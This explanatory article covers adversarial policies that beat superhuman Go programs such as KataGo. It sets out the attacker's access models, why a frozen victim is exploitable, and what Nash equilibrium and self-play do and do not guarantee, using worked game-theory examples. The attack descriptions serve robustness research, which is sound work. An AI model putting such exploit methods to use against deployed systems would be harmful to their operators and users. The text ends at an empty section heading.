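# Adversarial policies against narrowly superhuman AI, and what Nash equilibrium does and does not guarantee

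## Zero-sum games, self-play and adversarial policies

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular AI system using only legal play. The best-known case comes from Go, where the open-source program KataGo plays well above the level of the best human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but is otherwise bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games over a month on a public Go server, it was ranked around 17 kyu, roughly a beginner's grade.

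Game theory makes the result more surprising. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has strategies that no opponent can exploit. KataGo learned by self-play, playing against copies of itself, and Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, describes self-play as a method that approximates such strategies. One might therefore expect a program this strong, trained this way, to have no easily exploited weaknesses. Explaining why KataGo had one requires a few definitions, which rock-paper-scissors can illustrate.

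### The basic terms, in rock-paper-scissors

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, as when a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is three probabilities. In Go, a policy has to cover every position that could arise, and a neural network computes the probabilities, usually combined with a tree search.

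Take a player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same move gets these results against the rock-heavy player:

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (½ of games) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

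Always playing paper is the best response, meaning the strategy with the highest expected payoff against this fixed opponent. Mixing in other moves would lower that payoff.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time at equilibrium, and every policy averages zero against that mixture. Zero is also the value of the game, the average payoff each player can secure whatever the other does. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than that value a best response earns against it. It is 0.25 for the rock-heavy player, 1 for someone who always plays rock, and 0 for the equilibrium mixture.

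Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because finding a best response means going through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call the calculation barely feasible for a two-player form of limit poker with about 10^14 decision points. Go has roughly 10^170 decision points. Researchers can instead train an opponent and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on the system's exploitability.

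Exploitability is also a blunt measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The first is obviously the better player, yet both are maximally exploitable, since a best response beats either of them every time. The researchers suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. That matters a good deal for Go, where perfect play is out of reach and every program must have some losing line, so the interesting question is whether anyone can find it without much effort.

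KataGo is narrowly superhuman, meaning that it beats the best humans at one bounded task but is not a general agent. Many such systems learn by self-play, playing current or past copies of themselves and shifting towards whatever won. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of self-play's success to the gradual rise in difficulty it automatically provides, since the opponent is always at the learner's own level. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent for an online strategy game that learned without human games and held the top of the public one-on-one ladder over a two-month deployment.

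### What the attacker may do

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) set out the rules of attack that the later work on Go adopted. The attacker controls one of the two players and can take only the actions ordinarily available to that player. The system under attack, called the victim, plays a fixed policy with frozen weights.

Gleave and colleagues defend freezing the victim as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Freezing may still seem to favor the attacker, since a human who lost fifty games to the same trick would presumably adapt. But anyone who can download a program can also play against an unchanging copy for as long as they like.

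Attackers differ in how much they can learn about the victim. In the 2019 experiments the attacker had black-box access, so it could observe the victim's actions as often as it liked, but not the weights or internal activations. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker gray-box access, so it could feed any position into the victim's neural network and read the output, still without seeing the weights. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same rules and specifies that the attacker also cannot compute gradients through the victim, which would show directly which changes to the input do the most damage. Gray-box access helps the attacker plan. A Go program has to guess its opponent's replies when it searches ahead, and an attacker with this access can look up which moves the victim's network favours instead of assuming a sensible opponent.

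### Why a frozen victim is an easier target than an equilibrium

Once the victim stops changing, its moves are just part of the attacker's surroundings, like dice or gravity. The formal version starts from a two-player Markov game: a set of states, a set of actions for each player, rewards, and a rule T(s, a, b) for what happens next when the game is in state s, the attacker does a and the victim does b. If the victim's policy π is fixed, its action can be folded into the rule:

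T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(· | s)

The same substitution works for the rewards. With only one decision-maker left, the game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard single-player problem of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) states as a proposition that the optimal policy for this problem is exactly a best response to the fixed opponent.

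In rock-paper-scissors, the attacker's average payoffs for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 0.25 and −0.25. Without using any game theory, the attacker can identify paper as the best move with fair confidence by trying each move a few hundred times.

If the rock-heavy player also learns, it drifts towards scissors as the attacker settles on paper. Paper then starts losing, the attacker moves to rock, and the cycle continues. The payoff of each move changes while the attacker is still estimating it. Garrido-Merchán points out that the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, no longer applies when this happens. It always happens in self-play, because every improvement in the learner also changes its opponent.

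The attacker's task is easier for other reasons too. In rock-paper-scissors, a best response can be as simple as always playing paper, while the equilibrium requires mixing moves in the right proportions, which an algorithm that always takes its highest-valued action cannot represent. In a game the size of Go, the more important difference is how many situations each player must handle. A player who wants to be safe against everyone needs an adequate answer to anything an opponent might try, while the attacker needs answers to only one opponent, in the positions the two of them actually reach.

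An attack can still be hard in practice. If the victim remembers earlier play that the attacker cannot see, the attacker's single-player problem has hidden information. An attacker that starts with random moves also loses almost every game to a strong Go program and so has little to learn from, which is why Wang and colleagues had to begin training against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo. The proposition is about the optimum, and a training run may stop well short of it. A particular attacker with limited training can therefore miss a weakness that exists, so only a successful attack settles whether there is one.

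### Two things an adversarial policy is not

Early attacks on game-playing neural networks, which predate adversarial policies, altered the network's input. Researchers already knew that adding faint, carefully computed noise to a picture could make an image classifier misclassify it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the same method to systems that play Atari video games from the screen image. With full access to the networks, they tested four games and three training algorithms and found all the resulting policies vulnerable, though some less than others.

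An attacker in the real world can rarely change a victim's observations directly. Gleave and colleagues note that another driver can influence what a self-driving car's camera records but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. The same objection applies to board games. Wang and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Lan and others, who made KataGo play poorly on a small search budget by adding two chosen moves to the board. The altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move, and an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could just make it resign. With an adversarial policy, the victim faces only positions that the two players reached by following the rules.

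We also have to rule out that the attacker is simply a better player. Anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, or by letting the copy search deeper before each move, but this would reveal nothing about KataGo's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore track how much computation the attacker uses as well as how often it wins. Their attacker used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The 2019 attackers, which played against simulated robots, trained for less than 3% as many timesteps as their victims.

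The attacker could in principle be a stronger player than KataGo despite using less training compute, if its training method were more efficient. KataGo itself beat two earlier superhuman programs after training with comparatively little compute. The attacker's losses to weak opponents, such as human amateurs, are better evidence that it is not stronger overall. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays paper beats a player who favors rock, the rock-heavy player beats someone who always plays scissors, and scissors beats paper every time. This kind of cycle is called "non-transitivity", and it makes it impossible to rank the players from strongest to weakest. The Go results form the same cycle, with KataGo as the rock-heavy player, the attacker as paper and a human amateur as scissors.

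That evidence is imperfect because the Go attacker still planned as if its opponent were KataGo when it played humans, which presumably weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of human play would have helped much, because the attacker transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo, but this is a conjecture.

### Average play and worst-case play

Suppose the rock-heavy player joins a club where nine in ten members always play scissors and the rest always play paper. The player averages 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = +0.2 per game, enough to look strong. The worst case, against paper, remains −0.25 however many scissors players join. Ratings and match records are also averages over the opponents a player happened to face. "Superhuman" describes such an average against human experts, while exploitability measures the worst case.

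Gleave reasons in *Multi-Agent Vulnerabilities in Superhuman AI* that if AI systems are robust anywhere, it should be in zero-sum games, where performing well is almost synonymous with being hard to exploit. Self-play is itself adversarial because each copy benefits from the other's mistakes, so training should expose and remove the exploits that are easy to find. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues add that Go restricts an attacker to a limited set of legal moves each turn.

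The opposite view is that a system can play well on average without its worst-case failures being fixed. A learner that trains only against opponents much like itself gets no correction in positions that none of them would steer towards, and it can keep improving everywhere else for years. Tseng and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in Go, where practice against a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. On this view, the proofs about idealised self-play are correct, but nobody has run the procedure they describe on a game as large as Go.

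## What a Nash equilibrium guarantees and what it does not

If self-play produced an exact equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent could push the system's expected payoff below the value of the game, even after practising against a perfect copy of the system. This follows from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only this minimum expected payoff.

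### The minimax theorem

*Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Roth, 2026) illustrates the theorem with an election between Max and Min. Max can campaign on the economy or society, and Min can campaign on morality or tax cuts. The table shows Max's gains, which are also Min's losses.

| | Min: morality | Min: tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Max: economy | 3 | −1 |
| Max: society | −2 | 1 |

Suppose Max has to announce his strategy first. Announcing a single action would be a mistake, since Min would answer the economy with tax cuts and society with morality. If he announces that he will flip a coin, he gets 0.5 on average when Min replies with morality and 0 when she replies with tax cuts, so she picks tax cuts. He does best by choosing the economy with probability 3/7. He then gets 1/7 on average whichever reply Min picks, and she cannot lower it. If Min has to announce first, her best strategy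 is to choose morality with probability 2/7. Max again gets 1/7 on average whichever action he replies with, so it makes no difference who goes first.

Von Neumann showed that this holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write u(x, y) for Max's expected payoff when he chooses his actions with probabilities x and Min chooses hers with probabilities y. Then

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

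The left side is what Max can secure when he announces first, the middle is what he gets when Min announces first, and v is the value of the game. The players announce only their probabilities. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) lets the opponent know these probabilities but not the action drawn from them. The result was far from obvious at the time. According to Roth, Borel had proved it for games with five actions per player and thought it was false for larger ones.

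Moving second never hurts, because the second mover can see what the first has announced, so the left side cannot exceed the middle. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) proves this easy half in a short lemma. The harder part is showing that the left side and the middle are equal.

Roth starts from a thought experiment, and lecture notes from the University of Bonn's *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020) give the closing steps of the same kind of argument. Max and Min play the game repeatedly. In each round Min announces her probabilities and Max makes his best reply. Because Max always moves second, he averages at least the middle quantity. Min chooses her probabilities with a learning rule that has vanishing regret, which means that in the long run her average loss is at most slightly higher than if she had played the best single action in hindsight every round. The frequencies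 of Max's actions over the whole run form a mixed strategy, and against any mixed strategy Min has an action that holds him to the left-hand quantity or less. Max therefore averages at most the left-hand quantity plus a margin that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Since he also averages at least the middle quantity, the two quantities must be equal.

Von Stengel instead proves the minimax theorem with linear programming. Each player's problem is a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The two programs are duals, and a standard theorem shows that duals have the same optimum. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination* (2024) needs even less machinery and proves the result by eliminating variables from a system of inequalities. With the linear-programming version, anyone who can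 write down a game's payoff table can solve the game with ordinary software. For Go, the table would be too large to write down, because it would need a row for every complete plan of play.

### From the theorem to the guarantee

Take any equilibrium and call Max's strategy x\* and Min's y\*. Min cannot lower the payoff by switching, so x\* secures at least u(x\*, y\*) against everyone. Max cannot raise it by switching, so y\* holds him to at most u(x\*, y\*). By the minimax theorem, the most that Max can secure and the least that Min can hold him to are the same number, v. Hence u(x\*, y\*) = v, and

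u(x\*, y) ≥ v for every y

The inequality holds for every y, so it applies to each game even if Min has studied the source code for a year or changes her approach from one game to the next. Therefore, no adversarial policy can beat an exact equilibrium strategy by more than the value of the game.

The same notation gives a formula for exploitability:

exploitability(x) = v − min_y u(x, y)

A milder version of the rock-heavy player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Always playing paper is again the best response and averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a game, so the exploitability is 0.1. Few people would notice this lean towards rock in casual play, but an opponent who has found it can average 0.1 a game until the player changes strategy.

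Algorithms stop short of an exact equilibrium, so researchers also use an approximate version. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than ε by switching alone. If both players use the 40/30/30 mixture, for example, each could gain 0.1, so the pair is a 0.1-equilibrium. Each strategy in an ε-equilibrium has an exploitability of at most 2ε, because the two players' possible gains add up to at most 2ε. The payoff from their current play enters that sum once as a plus and once as a minus, so it cancels, leaving the sum of the two exploitabilities. In a game without draws, where a win scores +1, a loss −1 and the value is 0, an exploitability of 0.02 means that the best possible attacker wins 51% of the games. *Student of Games* (2021) and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) average the players'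 gains while other papers add them, so their figures are half as large for the same pair of strategies.

### One bad position in a million games

Because the formula takes a minimum over all opponents, a program can have an excellent record and still be about as exploitable as possible.

In a game with no draws and a value of 0, a program might play perfectly except in one position, which it misjudges and always loses from. If the opponents it trains against reach this position once in a million games, and each time the program scores one point less than the 0 it would otherwise expect, its average score falls by a millionth of a point per game. The result of a single game varies by about one point either way, so it would take something like a trillion games to distinguish a drop this small from chance. A match of a thousand games against similar opponents would have one chance in a thousand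 of including the position at all.

Against an opponent who knows how to force the position, the program loses every game, and its exploitability is 1, the largest possible value in this game. The same misjudgment lowers the program's expected score by a millionth of a point or by a whole point, depending on the opponent.

Here the system gets only one chance in a million training games to learn about the flaw, and an evaluation may miss it too. Fan and Farina observe that in large games, researchers often measure performance by playing the system against a fixed opponent it did not meet in training. Such a match tests for this flaw only if the opponent happens to steer the game towards it.

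How much the program loses depends on whether the opponent can force the position. If the program's own moves usually lead the game elsewhere and the opponent can reach the position in only one game in ten, the program loses 0.1 a game. A proven upper limit on exploitability would therefore guarantee a limit on how often any opponent can reach a lost position of this kind, which no record of past results can do, however long it is. If nobody can gain more than 0.01 a game, nobody can reach such a position more than once in a hundred games.

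### Limits that remain at an exact equilibrium

Now suppose the program has no such flaw and plays an exact equilibrium strategy. Its expected payoff is guaranteed to be at least the value of the game, but that value may be a loss. Kuhn poker is a toy game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and there is a single chance to bet one more chip. The value for the player who acts first is −1/18 of a chip per hand, so a perfect player in that seat loses on average to another perfect player. In Go, when the rules exclude draws, perfect play wins for one colour and loses for the other. A program playing the losing colour could resign on its first move and still have zero exploitability, because no strategy does better against a perfect opponent.

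Luck can also shift the result in either direction. Someone who always plays paper against the 40/30/30 player will be 10 points ahead on average after 100 games, but has roughly a one in eight chance of not being ahead.

The theorem also applies only to the game as specified. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors (they fall in) and loses to paper (it covers the well). Against a player who mixes the three usual moves equally, always choosing the well wins two-thirds of games on average and loses the rest, for an average gain of 1/3 per game. The same equal mixture therefore has an exploitability of zero in the three-move game and 1/3 in the four-move game.

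In no-limit Texas hold'em, players may bet almost any amount, which makes the full game too large to solve. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that successful programs compute an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version. If that version allows only a few bet sizes, the equilibrium guarantee no longer applies once an opponent bets some other amount. The program needs a rule for translating that bet into one it knows, and the guarantee does not cover the rule either.

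A mismatch can also arise in the scoring or in what the opponent knows. One issue in the attacks on KataGo was a dispute over which rules decide the winner of a Go game. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mixture is safe only while the opponent cannot tell which move the program will pick. An opponent who could predict the program's random numbers would win every game.

Even within the rules, an equilibrium strategy can play very badly in positions that its own earlier moves exclude. Suppose a perfect Go program always opens in a corner. It could have a rule to resign whenever its own first stone is at the centre of the board, and no opponent could exploit that rule, because no opponent can put the stone there. But the program might fail badly when it starts from a position it did not reach through its own play, as in a handicap game, an exhibition that starts from a famous position, or a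 game it takes over from a human. The attack by Lan and others that added two moves to KataGo's board was of this type, and even an exact equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to respond sensibly to it.

A Nash equilibrium strategy can also fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Suppose Min can choose a sound move, which leads to a draw, or a blunder, after which Max can either win or settle for a draw. If Min plays the sound move and Max's strategy is to settle for a draw after a blunder, neither gains by switching alone. Min would get a draw either way, and Max never has to choose as long as Min plays soundly. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium, even though Max would pass up a win if Min blundered. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter notion that requires best play from every position, including positions that nobody should reach. It rules out both Max's strategy and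 the resigning Go program. Low exploitability alone does not guarantee that a system meets this stricter standard.

### Exploiting weak opponents without becoming exploitable

Against an opponent who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability averages 0 points a game, while always playing paper averages 1. Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win much less than a strategy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. *Student of Games* describes an equilibrium strategy as perfect defence that can win if the opponent makes mistakes, but as this example shows, those mistakes don't guarantee a win.

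An unexploitable strategy can still fail to win a tournament. In *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a programmer recalls entering programs in an online rock-paper-scissors competition. The programmer's best entries won about 60–65% of their matches, and the leading programs won closer to 80%. A program that picked its moves at random would have been unexploitable, but it would have won only about as often as it lost. To do better, a program has to predict its opponents' moves, which gives them a way to exploit it by manipulating its predictions.

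In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to detect and exploit weak play by giving it a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. They tested it on Kuhn poker and on Leduc hold'em, a larger toy game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Against a set of deliberately flawed opponents in Leduc, it won about 1.0 big blind (the standard unit of stakes) per hand, compared with about 0.5 for a version trained only against copies of itself. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands from the program, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54, so about half of them came from adapting to the opponent.

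The program also played against a computed equilibrium strategy, to check that its basic play had not become weaker, and in Leduc poker its results came close to an equilibrium player's. This is limited evidence, because an equilibrium strategy does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even on average against an equal random mix of the three moves, even though no strategy is more exploitable. A trained attacker or a full best-response calculation would be a much better test.

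Other researchers start from the worst case. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), McCracken and Bowling introduced the "ε-safe" strategy, which can lose at most ε compared with a safe value. A player can adapt freely as long as every strategy it uses is ε-safe. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, states the consequence as a theorem. If every strategy available to the player has a worst case of at least v − ρ, the player expects at least v − ρ against any opponent, however it chooses among those strategies. An inaccurate model of the opponent can therefore reduce only the player's expected winnings above that minimum.

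Suppose we want to exploit the 40/30/30 player's lean towards rock but risk losing no more than 0.05 a game on average. One way is to play the equal mixture 95% of the time and paper the other 5%. This gains 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a game, but we lose 0.05 a game if the opponent switches to always playing scissors. A better way is to start from the equal mixture and move five percentage points from scissors to paper, leaving rock at a third. This doubles the gain to 0.01 without increasing the worst-case loss. Both gains are small compared with the possible loss because the opponent is only slightly flawed.

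In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found a far larger gap between these approaches in Leduc hold'em. Their method builds a cautious model of the opponent and looks for a reply, assuming the opponent follows the model only part of the time and can otherwise play anything. Against one opponent with many small flaws, assuming it followed the model half of the time captured 46% of the possible gain at 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. Before using a new strategy, the program computes the best response to it over the whole game tree and discards the strategy if its exploitability exceeds a preset limit. With a limit of 0.15, the program stayed within the limit, while a simple blend of equilibrium play and best response, based on the same model, had an exploitability of 2.04.

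The player also has to learn how the opponent plays, which is hard in poker because a player who folds does not show their cards. Guo points out that two opponents can bet and fold equally often while folding different hands, and that watching more of the same play never tells them apart. The player has to take some hands to showdown to see what the opponent holds, and this can be bad poker. Some of these observations can be made without worsening the player's worst-case result, but others require accepting some risk. While that risk is small, the rate at which the player can make them grows in proportion to it. An opponent may also play badly on purpose to lure the player out of a safe strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats this deception as a separate problem from unintentional errors in the model of the opponent.

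This is easiest in games small enough to solve. Jeary and Turrini adapt the idea for programs that have only an approximate equilibrium. They set the floor at the worst-case expected payoff of the program's own strategy, instead of at the value of the game, v. A program with an exploitability of 0.1 can then exploit weak opponents while keeping its expected payoff at or above v − 0.1. Setting this floor requires an upper bound on exploitability, but the available tests in Go give only lower bounds.

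### When there are several equilibria

Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, but many games have more. In two-player zero-sum games, it mostly doesn't matter which one a player picks. All equilibria have the same value, and *Student of Games* notes that they are interchangeable. If Max takes his strategy from one equilibrium and Min takes hers from another, the two strategies still form an equilibrium, so the players do not have to coordinate.

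The choice does matter against opponents who make mistakes. In Kuhn poker the first player can bluff with the jack at any rate from 0 to 1/3, as long as he bets the king three times as often, and all of these strategies have the same worst case of −1/18. Let him meet an opponent who never bets and folds to every bet. If he never bluffs, he averages 0, while at the maximum rate he averages 2/9 of a chip per hand. (Betting on every hand would earn a full chip, but that is not an equilibrium strategy.)

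Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested whether training can aim for a particular equilibrium. In a common type of self-play, a penalty keeps the learner close to a reference policy, mainly to stop it from cycling through strategies. Leal set the reference to a chosen equilibrium in five small games, and the learner ended up at or near it, with an average error of 0.007 in the probability being steered. In Kuhn poker, the worst-case payoff differed by only about 0.0001 across nine choices of equilibrium, as the theory predicts, but payoffs against fixed, flawed opponents depended on the choice. When Leal kept the reference fixed at a policy that was not an equilibrium, the result had an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25, so only true equilibria can be chosen without making the learner more exploitable. The games had only two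 to twelve decision situations each, and the study does not show that anyone could steer a large system so precisely.

### Three players

With a third player, most of the guarantee disappears, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Let three players each pick A or B. If all pick the same letter, nobody pays. Otherwise the lone dissenter pays 1 to each of the other two. A player's payoff is then:

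| | Others both pick A | Others both pick B | Others split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Player picks B | −2 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose each player flips a coin to choose A or B. Any one player's two opponents then both pick A a quarter of the time, both pick B a quarter of the time, and split half the time. Picking either letter therefore gives an average payoff of ¼ × 0 − ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 0. No player can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it is worth 0 to each player.

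If both opponents always pick A while the first player keeps flipping a coin, nobody loses anything when the coin comes up A, and the first player loses 2 when it comes up B. The first player therefore loses an average of 1 per game while still playing an equilibrium strategy. This can happen without a secret agreement between the opponents, because everyone always picking A is another equilibrium of the game, and they may have learned to play that one.

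With two players, the guarantee held because Max could lose only what Min gained. With three, one opponent's change of strategy can move money from the first player to the other opponent without profiting the one who changed. The equilibrium condition also considers only one player's change at a time. If just one opponent switches to always picking A, the coin-flipper still averages 0, and loses on average only when both have switched.

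Flipping a coin minimises a player's worst-case loss. A player who leans towards A loses more than 1 a game when both opponents always pick B, and one who leans towards B loses more than 1 when both always pick A. So the best result any player can guarantee is −1 a game, although the equilibrium is worth 0. Exploitability, the usual measure, does not capture this risk. Fan and Farina define it for any number of players as the average amount that each could gain by being the only one to change strategy. Three coin-flippers therefore have an exploitability of zero, but any one of them can still lose 1 a game. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, had no guarantee against this kind of loss.

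### Games that are not zero-sum

The guarantee can fail even with two players if their interests partly coincide. Roth's example is the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going together is worth 2 to the friend who prefers that concert and 1 to the other, and going to different concerts is worth 0 to both.

Meeting at Bach and meeting at Stravinsky are both equilibria, with different payoffs. Equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable: if each friend plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, they go to different concerts and both get 0. There is also an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. If the Stravinsky fan instead goes to Stravinsky every time, that friend still expects 2/3, but the Bach fan's expected payoff halves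 to 1/3. The Bach fan could guarantee an expected 2/3 against any strategy by going to Bach with probability 1/3, rather than the 2/3 used in this equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, playing an equilibrium strategy is the same as maximizing one's worst-case payoff, but in other games these two aims can conflict. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a compromise for multiplayer and non-zero-sum games, in which a player plans for opponents who do their worst with some probability ε and otherwise play a best response. The player has to choose ε, so the protection depends on how accurately the player guesses the opponents' hostility.

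### Why nobody can compute perfect play in Go

None of these complications affects Go, which has two players with strictly opposed interests. It is also a game of perfect information, since the players take turns and both see the whole board. Perfect play therefore requires no randomness.

Working backward from the end of the game shows which player can force a win. Every finished game is a win for Black or for White. An earlier position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is won for that player, and lost otherwise. Rules against repeating a position keep every game finite, so this procedure eventually reaches the empty board. A player with a won position can win by always moving to positions that are won for that player, even if the opponent predicts every move. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses every time because the opponent can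 use the prediction in the same round.

When it plays the colour that wins under perfect play, a program that always makes the same move in the same position therefore either wins every game or has a losing line that a well-informed opponent can repeat every time. It cannot be exploitable by only a small ε. A program that varies its moves can fall between these extremes if it follows a losing line only some of the time.

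The procedure is simple but infeasible for Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points. A computer that had marked a billion billion positions per second since the Big Bang would have marked only about 4 × 10^35 of them. A solver could skip many positions, because proving a win takes only one good move at each of the winner's turns and an answer to every reply. Even if that cut the total to its square root, about 10^85 positions would remain. Programs such as KataGo instead use a neural network to estimate who is winning and search a tiny part of the game tree. The minimax theorem does not limit how wrong those estimates can be in positions that rarely came up in training.

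## Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium

Suppose a program trains against itself until no change to its policy would win it more games against its current version. The policy is then a best response to itself, so two copies of the program playing each other are in a Nash equilibrium, and the minimax guarantee applies. The best argument for expecting self-play to produce an unexploitable program is therefore that training, if it converges, can converge only to an equilibrium.

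The argument works only if training settles, and does so because no better reply exists rather than because the algorithm failed to find one. Training can cycle forever, as it can in rock-paper-scissors, and in larger games it can also stop while a better reply still exists.

### Fictitious play

The simplest kind of self-play repeatedly replaces the current policy with a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from always playing rock, this leads to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each policy has an exploitability of 1, although beating the previous one in every game makes it look like progress. Making smaller changes doesn't solve this. Policy-gradient methods, which shift probability slightly towards actions that scored well, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating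 Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

In 1951 George Brown proposed a remedy, fictitious play, and Julia Robinson proved that it works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all the earlier policies, not just to the latest one. Starting from rock, the first nine rounds go like this:

| Round | Move added | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best reply to the average | Gain per game from that reply |
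|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | Scissors or rock | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | Rock | 1/7 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | Rock | 1/8 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | Rock or paper | 1/9 |

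The last column is the exploitability of the average strategy. It falls as 1/n over n rounds, and the average approaches playing each move a third of the time. This learner switches to the new move whenever two replies tie. A learner that keeps its old move at every tie repeats the same move in longer and longer runs, and after 100 rounds its average strategy still has an exploitability of 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the learner that switches.

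The individual policies never improve. In round 9 the learner's newest policy is to play rock every time, which is as exploitable as it was in round 1. To benefit from the convergence, a player has to use the average, for example by picking one of the past policies at random before each game and following it throughout. With neural networks, this means storing many old networks or training another one to imitate them. Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP* that developers normally keep only the last network, so what matters to them is "last-iterate convergence", meaning that the newest policy itself approaches an equilibrium.

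### AlphaZero and the conditions for convergence

Perfect play in Go requires no randomizing between moves, so a Go program could settle on a single best move in every position. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, trains a neural network that takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in self-play, a tree search starts from the network's output and tries out continuations, visiting moves more often if they turn out well. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's visits and its estimates match the results of the games, and the next search starts from the improved network.

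In the ideal case, self-play solves the game backward from the end. The search finds the right moves in the final positions, the network learns them, and searches that start one move earlier then get correct estimates from the network.

Self-play reaches an equilibrium only if training visits every relevant position repeatedly, the network has enough capacity to represent the right answer for all of them, and each update fits the network to its targets exactly. The relevant positions include any that an opponent could force, however strange, as well as those that arise between strong players.

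None of this holds for Go. Self-play mostly visits positions that the program's own moves lead to. AlphaZero adds random noise at the start of each search so that it tries some unpromising moves, but these occasional odd moves rarely lead to an odd plan that lasts for fifty moves. The network has far fewer weights than Go has positions, so it must generalise, and it may do so wrongly in positions unlike those in its training games. Training also proceeds by small, noisy adjustments and stops when the computing budget runs out.

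Training by small adjustments can end in a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change of policy although a large change would help. Suppose Max can take a safe draw or try a trick that requires five exact follow-up moves, with ten options each time. If he completes the trick, he wins unless Min knows the defence. If he makes a mistake, he loses. A learner choosing follow-up moves at random completes the trick about once in 100,000 attempts, so Max learns to take the draw. He then stops practising the trick, and Min never has to learn the defence. Both policies have stopped changing and appear strong, but an opponent who has mastered the trick beats Min every time. A deeper search during training might have found the trick and taught Min the defence.

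### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

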